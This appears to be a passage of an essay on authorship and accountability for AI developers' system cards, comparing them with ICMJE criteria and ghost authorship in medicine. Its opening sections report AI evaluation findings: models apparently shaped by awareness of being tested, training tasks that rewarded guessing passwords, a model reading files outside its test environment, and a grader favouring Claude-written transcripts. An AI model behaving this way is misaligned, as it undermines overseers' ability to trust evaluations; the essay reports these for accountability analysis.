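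Grader errors can greatly change a rate this low. If Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged only six honest episodes in every 10,000, those errors could account for the whole figure. If it missed cases, the true rate would be higher. The comparison with earlier models is somewhat more reliable, since the same grader would tend to make similar mistakes about all of them, but anyone relying on the figure needs to know how often the grader is wrong.

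Anthropic's alignment assessment involved tens of thousands of targeted test transcripts, too many for people to read unaided. Its experts read hundreds by hand, and models read the rest. For the following card, on Mythos 5.2, models also helped to interpret the tested model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading that activity goes through each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, meaning that awareness of being in a test had apparently shaped a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Somebody still has to work out what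 the percentage implies for the rest of the assessment.

Manual review early in training also caught at least one problem that the automated checks had missed. Some tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 presented a login screen without supplying a password, and so rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic had tested the tasks beforehand with older models, which were not capable enough to discover some of the tricks the new one would use. After a full audit, it concluded that about half of its computer-use training environments encouraged or allowed such tricks.

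The September card also has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of the assessed model, a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, which held most of the staff's discussion of the assessment. Anthropic instructed it to compare the draft with that discussion, look for material misrepresentations or missing concerns, and write a short opinion for publication.

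Mythos 5's review called the draft accurate and "unusually candid", and reported that the figures it had spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations were about what Anthropic had left out:

- Staff had grouped one incident, in which the model read files outside its test environment, with two other observations that the card covered only in aggregate.
- The card did not mention a borderline result on sensitive content.
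- The list of blind spots in Anthropic's automated audit was incomplete.

Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and explained the omissions. It said it needed third parties' permission to describe the two observations, and that it considered neither as concerning as the incident it had reported. It also said that the borderline result was within the range of noise, and that the staff discussion of blind spots had mainly concerned behaviours too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise.

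No outside reader could have made this comparison, and the reservations are specific enough to be useful. However, one of Anthropic's models wrote the review, on Anthropic's instructions, about a text that Anthropic wrote. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, the first model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7. This does not count against the September review, which a different model produced, but it would matter if Mythos 5.1 reviewed a later card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a similar section, so the practice is not limited to system cards.

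Judged only by what it did, Mythos 5 has a better claim to meeting criterion 2 than an executive who approved the chapter without comment, because it compared the text with the record and criticised the substance.

### Why ICMJE excludes AI authors

ICMJE excludes AI models from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality, however well they perform. The section on AI that the committee added in January 2026 applies the same principle to everyone involved in publishing. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans "ultimately responsible" for checking anything produced with AI, and tells authors not to list or cite AI as an author. *Use of AI by Authors* says that authors should review and edit AI output carefully, and that failing to disclose the use of AI can in some circumstances count as misconduct.

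The philosophical case for excluding models from authorship is less settled than the rule. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, discusses an objection by Levy, who points out that in large human collaborations, too, often nobody can answer for the whole paper. If those people can still be authors, this inability is a weak reason for excluding a model. Mirończuk replies that contributors need only be able to understand, justify and defend the claims within their own contribution, an ability he calls authorial warrant. On his account, a model lacks this ability even for a single claim and is not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility.

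The second half of this reply is more convincing than the first. Mythos 5 gave reasons for its reservations, and a reader who disputed them could question the same model and might get good answers. People disagree about whether that amounts to understanding, but ICMJE's rule is justified either way, because Mythos 5 has no authority to correct the card and nothing to lose if its review was careless.

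### What people still have to answer for

Excluding the model from authorship does not by itself ensure that a person takes responsibility for its output. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) uses the term "unowned judgment" for a decision or claim that AI has shaped and that no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind. Ye's example is a peer reviewer who submits objections written by a model and cannot defend them. The same could happen with a system card if a writer copied a grading model's figure into a chapter and an executive approved the chapter, each assuming that someone else had checked the figure.

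ICMJE asks authors to report AI writing assistance in the acknowledgments and the use of AI for data collection or analysis in the methods. Anthropic named Opus 4.8 as the grader and printed the instructions for Mythos 5's review, which is more than most researchers disclose. Mirończuk cites an analysis by He and Bu in which about 70% of journals had a policy on AI models, but only about 0.1% of the articles examined since 2023 disclosed any use. Such disclosure is useful, but naming the model that did the grading does not show whether anyone checked its grades.

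Mirończuk separates routine delegation, such as having a model correct grammar, from cognitive delegation, in which the model's output becomes a basis for the claims. Grading episodes for cheating is cognitive delegation, which he considers permissible if people evaluate the result in a way that suits the task, even if they could not have produced it themselves. For a grading model, someone might reread samples of the episodes it flagged and the episodes it passed, and estimate how often it was wrong. Mirończuk also argues that controlling the design and giving final approval are not enough when model outputs shape scientific claims. By that standard, a signatory could not take responsibility for a grading model's results just by approving the card.

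Ye proposes that institutions decide in advance which judgments a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct. In a system card, these would include the choice of grading model, the instructions it received, the step from a measured rate to a level of risk, and decisions about what to leave out. Mythos 5 pointed to the missing result on sensitive content, but someone at Anthropic had decided to leave it out because it was within the range of noise. That person should be able to explain how they knew it was noise.

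## Guest, gift and ghost authorship

Honorary authorship means naming someone as an author who did not earn it. It is called guest authorship when the name lends prestige to the paper, and gift authorship when the credit is a favour, for example to a head of department. Ghost authorship means leaving out someone who did earn a place. *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* lists drug company employees, marketing writers, and junior staff who write for elected or appointed officials among its examples of ghost authors.

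*Authorship* distinguishes ghost authorship from ghost writing, in which the hidden person wrote some of the text but did too little to count as an author. An acknowledgment is enough to correct ghost writing. Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues (2009) explain in *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* that many journals and editors' associations let professional writers work on a paper without being listed as authors, provided that the paper acknowledges their role.

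### What is wrong with each practice

The simplest complaint is that credit goes to the wrong people. Universities hire and promote researchers partly on their publications, so a gift author gains from other people's work. *And the credit goes to …* (Pruschak and Hopp, 2022), a survey of 2,222 social scientists, describes how some senior researchers demand a place on the byline in return for a job, supervision or funding, and some colleagues trade places on each other's papers. Ghost authors may lose credit because more powerful co-authors refuse to share it. Others choose to stay hidden, sometimes because they think the findings are weak and fear for their careers.

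Guest authorship also misleads readers about the quality of a paper. A famous name can make a journal more likely to accept it, particularly when the reviewers know who the authors are. Readers may reasonably assume that an eminent specialist has examined the data and would not risk their reputation on a weak result, when the specialist may never have seen the data.

Ghost authorship can hide a financial interest. When a drug company pays a freelance writer to draft a favourable article and only an academic's name appears on it, readers have no reason to treat the conclusions with extra caution.

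Both practices also leave a paper without anyone who can answer for it. A guest author cannot explain an analysis that someone else did. A ghost author could, but critics don't know who that person is, or even that there is one. In *A portrait of commissioned literature*, Bernisson (2026) observes that responsibility for the content of industry-funded articles formally rests with the byline authors, not with the medical writers or the drug companies.

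### What surveys of authors found

In *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors*, Flanagin, Carey and colleagues (1998) sent a confidential questionnaire to 1,179 corresponding authors of articles published in 1996 by three large general medical journals and three smaller ones. They received replies for 809 articles, of which 19% had honorary authors, 11% had ghost authors and 2% had both.

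Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues (2011), in *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals*, repeated the survey for articles published in 2008 in six leading journals, and 630 of 896 corresponding authors replied. Ghost authorship had fallen to 7.9%. Some of that decline may be due to the choice of journals, since only three of the six had been in the earlier survey.

Honorary authorship had hardly changed overall, at 17.6%. But among original research articles, the type most like a report of evaluations, the rate rose from 16.3% to 25%, according to Times Higher Education's *Research Intelligence*.

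Both surveys asked people to report a practice that reflects badly on them, so the true rates may be higher, as Wislar and colleagues suspected. They also noted that the six journals had stricter rules than many others, so rates elsewhere in medicine could be quite different.

### Why the estimates vary

The most recent systematic review, by Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024), in *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, combined 19 surveys in which researchers answered questions about one particular publication. The results depend heavily on the question:

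| Question about the publication | Respondents answering yes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did any co-author contribute too little to deserve authorship? | 26% | 6 surveys, 2,758 respondents |
| Did any co-author contribute too little, given the ICMJE criteria? | 18% | 11 surveys, 4,272 respondents |
| Did any co-author do nothing beyond tasks such as supervising, obtaining funding or approving the manuscript? | 51% | 15 surveys, 5,111 respondents |
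| Did anyone suggest that you include an honorary author? | 10% | 11 surveys, 3,663 respondents |
| Did you, as first author, include an honorary author? | 16% | 2 surveys, 823 respondents |

These figures come from overlapping but different sets of surveys, so the wording may not explain all of the variation. For instance, half of the surveys behind the 26% figure were about radiology. *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine* made a fairer comparison by asking the same people two questions. It found that 14.7% of respondents thought they had an honorary co-author, while 41.9% reported a co-author who had done only tasks that do not earn authorship.

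A respondent can report that a colleague obtained the funding and approved the manuscript without accusing the colleague of undeserved authorship, because the researchers running the survey make that judgment. Many respondents probably also define authorship more loosely than ICMJE does. Some of the co-authors behind the 51% figure might qualify under the less demanding McNutt formula, for which substantive revision of the text is enough.

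The form on which authors declare their contributions can affect how many of them appear to be honorary authors. *Authorship Criteria and Disclosure of Contributions* (2004) compared published contributions with the ICMJE criteria at three journals that used different forms. It found honorary authors on 60% of articles in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 21% in the *BMJ* and 4% in *JAMA*. Differences in authors' behavior probably don't explain the whole gap. Most of the honorary authors did not meet criterion 2 because they declared no part in drafting or revising the text, and a form that prompts people to declare such a part will make fewer of them look honorary.

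Some figures cover a whole career or include other people's conduct. *A Systematic Review of Research on the Meaning, Ethics and Practices of Authorship* pooled 14 surveys and found that 29% of researchers reported their own or others' experience of authorship misuse, which is not the same as the share of papers with an honorary author.

Figures for ghost authorship are even easier to misread. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Ghost guardians* (2011) cited a survey of medical writers for a 2008 ghostwriting rate of 42%. A reader pointed out that 42% was the share of professional writers' contributions that went unacknowledged, not the share of all papers with a ghostwriter. *Systematic review on the primary and secondary reporting* (Stretton, 2014) found that other authors had also miscited estimates of ghostwriting, and that the evidence was limited and often out of date.

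Documents can reveal ghost authors whom a survey would miss. In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (2007), Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied 44 trials that drug companies had started and Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. They compared each trial's protocol, the plan written beforehand, with the published article to find people who had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the manuscript but whom the article did not mention. They found such ghost authors in 33 trials (75%), and the figure rose to 91% when they included people whom the article had thanked but who deserved authorship.

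In 31 of the trials, the ghost authors were statisticians. Only five protocols identified their author, in each case a company employee, and none of the five appeared in the published article, although under one protocol its author was to be listed on the byline. Flanagin and colleagues surveyed all kinds of articles and this study covered only industry trials, so the gap between their 11% and this study's figure does not measure how much authors conceal. Statisticians often do the work on which a trial's conclusions depend, and an editor reading only the byline would not have known that they were missing.

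Bernisson's more recent but less direct evidence suggests that the problem persists. She collected 4,784 papers from the websites of medical writing companies and from documents released in litigation. The acknowledgments of 868 papers named such a company, as did the bylines of 1,609. By these counts, at least 2,307 papers (48%) named one in neither place. Her software searched the acknowledgments for known company names, so it may have missed some mentions.

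Meursinge Reynders and colleagues rated the certainty of all their evidence as low or very low, and most of the surveys had response rates below 50%. They also found that honorary authorship, as measured by tasks, fell by about 1.3% a year between 2011 and 2021. Each figure is worth quoting only with the question used to obtain it. Still, a substantial share of medical papers had honorary authors under every approach except the most favourable contribution forms, even though the field has had the criteria for decades.

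### The rofecoxib papers

The drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Lawsuits against Merck made internal documents public, and in 2008 Ross and colleagues used them to examine how the company had produced papers about the drug. They described Merck employees preparing manuscripts on clinical trials, sometimes with help from publishing companies, and then recruiting academics as authors, often listed first or second. For review articles, Merck's marketing staff planned the manuscripts and hired companies to write them before looking for an academic author.

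Merck denied any wrongdoing, as Our Bodies Ourselves' *More Controversy Surrounding Merck and Vioxx* noted at the time. *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical Centers in the United States* (Lacasse and Leo, 2010) cites the judgment that ghostwritten articles on rofecoxib (Vioxx) probably contributed to lasting injuries and deaths by misinforming doctors and patients about the risks.

A writer for the magazine The Rheumatologist searched the same documents and confirmed that some of the papers had ghostwriters and that some listed authors in an inappropriate order. But the writer also found that Ross and colleagues had implicated people on very thin evidence. For one review article by a single specialist, the only document containing the specialist's name was an unrelated grant request to a different company that cited the specialist's work. Outsiders who had to reconstruct authorship from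 a company's files could not reliably tell which of the named authors were guests.

Merck was entitled to publish the evidence it had produced. It could have listed its own employees first and let readers judge the results as a company's account of its own drug. Listing academics first instead made the papers look more independent than they were.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that wrote up its own safety tests and then persuaded an outside evaluator to sign the text. METR's contributions to Anthropic's system cards differ because METR wrote the summaries itself. An outside organisation that only approved the developer's summary would be much closer to a guest author, even if every number in it was right.

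### A test for AI documents

Readers of medical journals expect the named authors to have done the work and written the paper themselves. *Ghostwriting* (2009), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine* about another set of court documents, accuses drug companies of exploiting this expectation. Readers of an AI developer's documents may expect something different, especially when the byline is the company's name. The comparison with guest, gift or ghost authorship therefore holds only when a credit, a signature or a missing name misleads readers about who did or checked the work.

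### Marketing and finance staff on a contributor list

OpenAI's contributor list for GPT-4o looks at first like gift authorship on a large scale. Its heading begins with the word "Authorship", and it includes groups for communications, pricing and finance, few of whose members could meet ICMJE criterion 1 for a safety document.

The reply is that a list stating each person's role does not mislead readers. A reader who finds a name under go-to-market work knows roughly what that person did and will not take them for an expert on biological weapons. Gift authorship in medicine works because a byline does not show which names are gifts. OpenAI's list also credits people for the model and its launch, and marketing and finance staff did contribute to those.

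This reply is mostly right, but it depends on the roles staying attached to the names. Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models listed 222 core contributors, who had worked on the project for at least two thirds of its duration, and 311 other contributors, who had worked on it for at least a fifth. Language Log's *AI Hyperauthorship*, a post on a linguistics blog, quoted these definitions and then added the two groups together as "533 authors". A research paper had prompted the post by listing 65 names as authors in its citation of Llama 3. Meta's list did not call these people authors, but readers did, and anyone who saw only the citation would not have seen the roles.

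The people concerned get some undeserved academic credit. That is a small harm in a safety document, where it matters more whether readers overestimate how many people examined the evidence. The 55 people under "System Card Contributions" are a better test than the finance staff, because OpenAI did not give their individual roles. If a large share of them had only edited the language or checked the layout, the parallel would hold for those people, because a reader who took the group for 55 safety experts would be badly misled.

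Executives could also be listed as contributors because of their rank, as some heads of department are. *Automatically listing senior members of departments as co-authors is highly prevalent* pooled ten surveys in which 20% of health researchers reported that their department put a senior member on every paper it submitted. About half of the respondents thought this was never or rarely justified. OpenAI put most of its senior executives in a separate leadership group, so readers can at least see that they are listed as leaders. If the same executives were moved into the system card group without having worked on the card, they would in effect be gift authors.

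Google's list for Gemini 2.5 is harder to defend this way because it calls 3,295 people authors. Readers who know the conventions of large technical projects will understand that most of those listed helped build the models, but a doctor or regulator used to the ICMJE criteria might think that all of them had reviewed and approved the safety chapters.

### An executive's signature

An executive who signs a risk report without having run any of the evaluations resembles a guest author. In both cases, a well-known person vouches, or appears to vouch, for other people's work, and the name may reassure readers who cannot judge the evidence. The surveys of honorary authorship also count approval among the tasks that do not justify authorship. In the orthopaedic survey, about 30% of respondents had a co-author who did only tasks of this kind, such as approving the manuscript.

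In *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, Stern and Lemmens (2011) argue that guest authors commit legal fraud by claiming credit for an article that someone else wrote. An executive who signs a system card or safety case only as "approved by" does not claim to have written it.

The executive's interest is also plain, because a chief executive's signature draws attention to the company and few readers would mistake the head of an AI company for an independent judge of its models. Merck, by contrast, benefited from academic names because they drew attention away from the company.

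Whether the parallel holds depends on the words next to the signature and on what the executive did. An executive who had read only a two-page summary could accurately write "I approve this report on the advice of the safety team", but "I have examined the evidence and find it sound" would be false and would mislead readers about who had checked the report. An unexplained signature is riskier than either statement, because some readers will assume that the executive studied the evidence and others will assume that a lawyer asked for the signature.

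An executive could also become a guest author in the ordinary sense by publishing, under their own name, a safety argument that the safety team wrote. The Council of Science Editors counts staff who write for officials as ghost authors if nobody discloses their part, even though many readers assume that staff draft such texts. A sentence thanking the staff would easily fix the problem.

Few of these questions currently arise for the documents themselves, because the recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI name no approver on the title page, and guest authorship requires a named person. If developers start naming the people who approve their reports, they will need to say exactly what each person is approving.

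### Evaluators behind a corporate byline

Like the statisticians whom Gøtzsche and colleagues found missing from trial reports, the unnamed people who run a developer's evaluations work for the company whose product is being tested. They produce numbers on which the conclusions depend, and outsiders cannot find out who they are. Under ICMJE's standards, those who also met criteria 2 to 4 would qualify as authors.

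One reply is that the unnamed employees may have agreed to company credit. Some would rather not have their names on a contested document, and those who work on weapons or security may have good reason to worry about their safety. The Council of Science Editors accepts anonymous publication in extremely rare cases, when an author can credibly claim that being named would cause serious hardship, such as a threat to personal safety or job loss.

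Consent to going uncredited doesn't remove every objection, however. Professional ghostwriters in medicine also agree to stay hidden, and drug companies pay them for it. They can't complain that someone stole their credit, but readers can still wrongly believe that an independent academic wrote the paper.

A better defence is that a corporate byline hides no such interest. When Anthropic writes that "we" tested a model, readers know the company is reporting on its own product and can discount the result. Leaving out the statisticians was more serious because every trial report had clinicians among its authors, and some had no company employees.

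A corporate byline still doesn't show who answers for a particular result. The Council of Science Editors allows a group to publish under its own name if every member qualifies as an author and at least one acts as guarantor of the content. A developer's system card usually gives no assurance of either. This is a weakness, but readers can see it, so it isn't deceptive in the way ghost authorship is.

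It would become so if the byline gave a false account of who did the work. Suppose a developer hired a consulting firm to run its biology evaluations and write the chapter on them, then published it as its own safety team's work. Readers would credit the team with knowledge it did not have and direct their questions to people who could not answer them. It would be worse if employees designed a test and analysed the results, and the card described the work as an independent assessment. Readers would trust it because it seemed independent, much as doctors trusted the academics on the rofecoxib papers.

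## Accountability for the whole work

Readers may expect an executive who signs a system card to answer for its contents. Criterion 4 requires every author to agree to do the same, but whether someone who did none of the work can agree to this depends on what the criterion covers.

### What criterion 4 requires

Suppose a system card reports a biology result that came from the wrong version of the model. An outside researcher notices the mistake and writes to the executive who signed the card. What the executive has done wrong, if anything, depends on what the signature meant:

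- If it vouched for the card, the executive asserted something false, and may have lacked adequate grounds for it.
- If it made the executive answerable, nothing has gone wrong yet. The executive keeps the promise by having someone check the logs and correct the card, and breaks it by ignoring the letter.
- If it made the executive liable, a court or regulator may impose a penalty. Depending on the law, good grounds and a prompt correction may not be a defence.

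Criterion 4 fits answerability best. Under it, authors agree to be "accountable for all aspects of the work in ensuring that questions" about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved. The words "accountable for all aspects of the work" would suggest vouching on their own, but the rest of the sentence limits what the author is accountable for. Criteria 1 to 3 cover what an author has done by publication, whereas criterion 4 is a promise about what the author will do later, and it mentions no penalty. ICMJE doesn't specify who investigates, so an author can keep the promise by passing a question to the colleague who did the work and making sure it is properly answered.

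ICMJE also expects authors to have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' work. An author with good grounds for that confidence is close to vouching for the work. A promise to investigate problems does not require such confidence. A hospital, for example, can promise to investigate every complaint about a surgeon without having any opinion of the surgeon.

ICMJE holds members of large groups to a higher standard, expecting them to have "full confidence in the accuracy and integrity" of the other authors' work. They can judge integrity mostly from what they know of their colleagues, but to judge accuracy they have to assess the results. The higher standard is odd, because a member of a large group will know fewer of the co-authors and understand less of their work. In its 2013 notice on the new criterion, ICMJE also wrote that each author needs to understand the full scope of the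 work.

In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) argues that criterion 4 fails on either of two readings. If it means that authors can themselves account for the accuracy of the work, he argues, many people on medical bylines could not meet it, and for some papers nobody could. He finds it "too undemanding" if it means only that authors can set up procedures for checking the work, because someone could do that without having been involved in the research, and a research coordinator would probably be better at it.

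This complaint is less serious because criterion 4 doesn't have to pick out the authors by itself. Criteria 1 and 2 already keep a coordinator who contributed nothing else off the byline, even if criterion 4 would not. Levy's remark about the coordinator also supports the idea that a signatory can be accountable for a document without being its author.

In *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication*, McNutt, Bradford and colleagues (2018) tried to make the criterion clearer by separating authors' responsibility for their own work from their responsibility for other people's. Authors are personally accountable for their own contributions. They must also ensure that questions about any other part, "even ones in which the author was not personally involved", are investigated and resolved, and that the outcome is recorded in the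 literature.

Without such a split, it is harder to say what an innocent co-author is obliged to do when a colleague has committed fraud. *Revise the ICMJE Recommendations regarding authorship responsibility!* (2018) finds the guidelines unclear about misconduct and traces the problem to criterion 4. If the criterion is about answerability, the innocent co-author is not to blame for the fraud but would be to blame for refusing to help uncover it. The Council of Science Editors asks for less. Its white paper, according to *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, holds authors accountable for the parts they did and does not suggest that anyone is responsible for what other contributors do. Under that rule, it would often be acceptable to reply "ask someone else", the answer that led ICMJE to add criterion 4.

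Vouching for a paper and answering for it can also be separate jobs. In *What's the Point of Authors?*, Habgood-Coote proposes replacing authorship with several roles, including a spokesperson, who coordinates responses to criticism and decisions about retraction, and a guarantor, who vouches that every claim in the paper is true. Criterion 4 is much closer to the spokesperson's role than to the guarantor's.

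### The argument that a non-author can meet it

If criterion 4 is about answerability, there is a short argument that someone who neither wrote a safety document nor ran any of its evaluations can meet it:

P1. Criterion 4 requires a person to ensure that questions about the document receive a proper investigation and a resolution.

A person who is accountable for the whole work needs the authority to order an inquiry, access to the records, the competence to judge the findings, and the power to correct or withdraw the document.

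P3. None of these requires having written the document or run the tests.

A signatory can meet criterion 4 without meeting criteria 1 and 2, and is then accountable for the document without being its author.

The conclusion follows only if the four conditions in P2 are together sufficient for meeting criterion 4, not just necessary. If criterion 4 also required a fifth condition that only authors meet, P1 to P3 could all be true and C false.

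The conditions follow fairly directly from the criterion's wording. An investigation needs someone who can order it and records to examine. Making sure it is appropriate takes some competence, and resolving a question may mean changing the document. In the example of the wrong model version, the signatory would need to be able to tell staff to look into it, see which version they had tested, understand why the version matters, and publish a correction.

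P2 seems too strong for ordinary authors. A doctoral student cannot order a professor to open the laboratory's files, and usually cannot retract a joint paper alone. Habgood-Coote cites Wray and Andersen's survey of retractions from *Science*, in which most notices were signed by all of the paper's authors. If every author needed all four powers personally, many junior researchers would fail criterion 4.

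In journals, however, other people can use the powers that the student lacks. The student can write to the editor, the editor can ask the university to investigate, and the journal can itself retract the paper. A company that publishes its own system card has no editor above it, so whoever promises to resolve questions about the card needs the four powers or a reliable way to get someone who has them to act. P2 is therefore more plausible for a developer's document than for a journal article.

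Normal practice in inquiries gives P3 some support. A hospital looking into a death during surgery would not put the surgeon in charge, and a university investigating a paper would look for investigators who had no part in it. Doing the work helps a person explain it but can make them a worse judge of whether it was done properly.

Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, nevertheless deny something close to P3, holding that a named author who has not contributed "cannot be accountable for the actual research". They are writing about honorary authors, and by accountability they partly mean being open to blame for defects in the work. Someone who took no part in a test cannot have run it badly, but a signatory who receives a credible report that it went wrong and does nothing is to blame for failing to act.

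Kiermer and colleagues also accept that holding every author accountable for everything is often unrealistic. They want at least some authors to make sure that questions get resolved even about parts they did not work on. If someone can do this for the nine tenths of a paper they did not work on, it is hard to see why they must have contributed the other tenth. A biologist who wrote one chapter of a 200-page system card is probably less able than an executive to get a question about the cybersecurity chapter investigated.

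Their other principle, that credit and accountability are inseparable, challenges the conclusion more directly. It implies that an accountable signatory who is not an author is either getting too little credit or is not really accountable. But the main reason for tying the two together is to stop people from taking credit for a work and then disowning it when it goes wrong. A signatory who accepts accountability without claiming authorship does not create this problem, and a line recording who approved the card would give them whatever credit is due.

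### Vouching for work one cannot assess

A critic might reply that readers want a signatory to tell them whether the card is right, rather than promise to investigate, and that a signatory who cannot assess the evidence cannot do this. This critic is objecting to P1, claiming that accountability must include vouching, whatever the wording of criterion 4, and that nobody can vouch for work they cannot assess.

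Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considers a layperson who believes something because an expert does. The layperson has not carried out the inquiry and may be unable to do so, judge its merits or even understand it. Hardwig argues that the belief can still be rational if the layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it. Otherwise, most of what people believe in a complex society would be irrational, and the proportion would rise as the society learned more.

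Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, about particles containing charm quarks. One of the authors, William Bugg, told him how the team worked. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then analysed it, measuring 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charm. Hardwig writes that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article.

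He leaves two descriptions open. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the group knows it and each member is entitled to say "we know" but not "I know". The second description fits the corporate byline fairly well. When Anthropic writes that "we" concluded something about a model, the word may be accurate even though no single employee could defend the whole conclusion, whereas an executive who signed the same sentence with "I" would be claiming more.

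On either description, an executive can have adequate grounds to vouch that competent people carried out the tests, had enough time and reported what they found. An executive may be well placed to make this claim because it is about the people and the process.

An executive's signature does not add to the evidence about the model. Hardwig points out that the case for a proposition is no stronger after a layperson learns that an expert has evidence for it. A chain of people relying on each other has to end with someone who holds the evidence. If a reader trusts the executive, who trusts the safety lead, who trusts the engineer, the reader's confidence still depends on what the engineer did. The signature is useful only to the extent that the executive found out whether the people further down the chain deserved trust.

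Hardwig also allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is hiding a mistake or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. These concerns matter more to a layperson than to another expert, because another expert can test the argument. In a later paper (1991), he made trust in the character of other researchers central to scientific knowledge. Executives at a developer mostly rely on their own employees, who have an interest in the company's success and may know which answer their superiors hope for. An executive who wants to vouch for the employees' work therefore needs better grounds than their qualifications.

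P2 has a further difficulty. According to Hardwig, a layperson can raise objections but must let the expert decide whether those objections are any good. An executive who always has to defer in this way probably lacks the competence to judge an answer. They could ask a second expert, but Hardwig notes that this only extends their reliance on experts.

Someone who has promised to answer for a document can have an independent specialist investigate a disputed result, and relying on that specialist may be enough. The signatory needs enough understanding to see that a question is serious, choose a suitable person to look into it, and notice when the reply doesn't address it. Suppose a critic complains that the testers did not try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, and the staff reply that they calculated the score correctly. An executive who accepts this as an answer lacks the competence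 that P2 requires, although they could acquire it without learning to run the test.

### A signatory who wants the release

A person can have everything P2 lists as enabling an investigation and still not want to investigate. An executive who is eager to release a model, or has already released it, has a motive to leave an awkward question alone. Because they have the authority to order an inquiry, they can also decide against one.

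Academic authors have a similar conflict of interest, since a retraction can damage a career, and ICMJE makes them accountable anyway. It also recommends that editors send all correspondence about a paper to every listed author, so a corresponding author cannot hide a critical letter from the co-authors. Any co-author can insist on an answer, and so can the editor. An executive who receives the only copy of a complaint about a system card does not face that pressure.

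In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They want independent auditors with access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. To keep the auditors independent, they propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry.

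The objection shows that the four conditions are not quite enough, because an agreement to investigate is worth little if the person who made it can ignore it without anyone noticing. An executive with the four powers may still be able to meet criterion 4, since people often keep promises that are against their interests.

A fifth condition, that the signatory has no interest in the outcome, would disqualify almost every senior person at a developer, and most scientific authors too. A better remedy is to make sure that someone other than the signatory can also start an inquiry. Questions about the document could go to several people, including someone outside the management, and a signatory who decided not to investigate could be required to record the reason. C is still reasonable under this arrangement. The signatory's accountability then depends partly on the company's procedures.

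### Many hands

When a system card turns out to be wrong, each person who worked on it may have had only a small part in the error. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for them. Thompson rejected the easy answer that the person at the top of the hierarchy is responsible, and preferred to look at what each official had done. Making an executive accountable for a whole system card can seem very similar to the answer he rejected.

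Some philosophers think that the question of who is accountable for the whole work has no good answer in large scientific collaborations. Kukla (2012), in *Author TBD*, argues that the decentralised collaborations behind the most respected medical research leave it "in an important sense unauthored". On this view, medical ghostwriting is an extension of practices that researchers already accept.

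Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg develop the point with a historical contrast, which Habgood-Coote discusses. Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, employed political refugees and unemployed hairdressers to compute tables of trigonometric and logarithmic functions. The workers did almost nothing but add and subtract. Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg argue that only Prony, perhaps with the mathematicians who helped set up the calculations, could vouch for the tables, defend them and revise them. The tables had many contributors but in effect one author, because one person controlled the methods and how the workers applied them.

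Huebner and colleagues describe what they call radically collaborative research, such as multi-site medical trials, high-energy physics and climate modelling. Specialists at different institutions make decisions that other specialists cannot assess, and nobody has a view of the whole, as Prony did. Huebner and colleagues conclude that no individual or group can claim to be the author. Habgood-Coote agrees that such a paper has no authors if authorship is about taking responsibility, but thinks that every contributor is an author if it is about credit.

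Like Prony, an executive at an AI company can give orders to everyone who worked on the card, but unlike him, they have usually not set the methods and could not explain all of them. Huebner and colleagues' argument is therefore strong against an executive who claims to vouch for the card, but much weaker against one who promises to have questions investigated. A company is better placed to investigate them than a trial spread over many hospitals, where no one person may be able to make every site open its records.

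The argument does affect answerability when nobody can recover the knowledge. Levy mentions scientific models that researchers developed over so long that nobody can now reconstruct how they did it. Something similar could happen to an evaluation within months. If nobody wrote down why the team chose a threshold or which methods the testers tried, an executive who ordered an inquiry could learn very little. Anyone who agrees to answer for a document should therefore care what staff record during testing.

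Thompson worries about blaming the person at the top, but criterion 4 does not depend on finding out who caused an error. A company can decide before publication who will deal with questions, and that person has to deal with them whoever is at fault. This would be unfair if it excused everyone else, but an engineer who falsified a result would still be responsible for it, whether or not an executive had agreed to have it investigated.

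Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, makes a similar distinction. He argues that individuals can be responsible for their own shortcomings in an inquiry, but that individual responsibility cannot replace the group's. Someone who is not responsible for the group's error might still be responsible for breaking a commitment on which the collaboration depended. An agreement to have questions investigated is such a commitment, and an executive who broke it would be at fault even if they could not have known that the original result was mistaken.

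### Evaluators without authority

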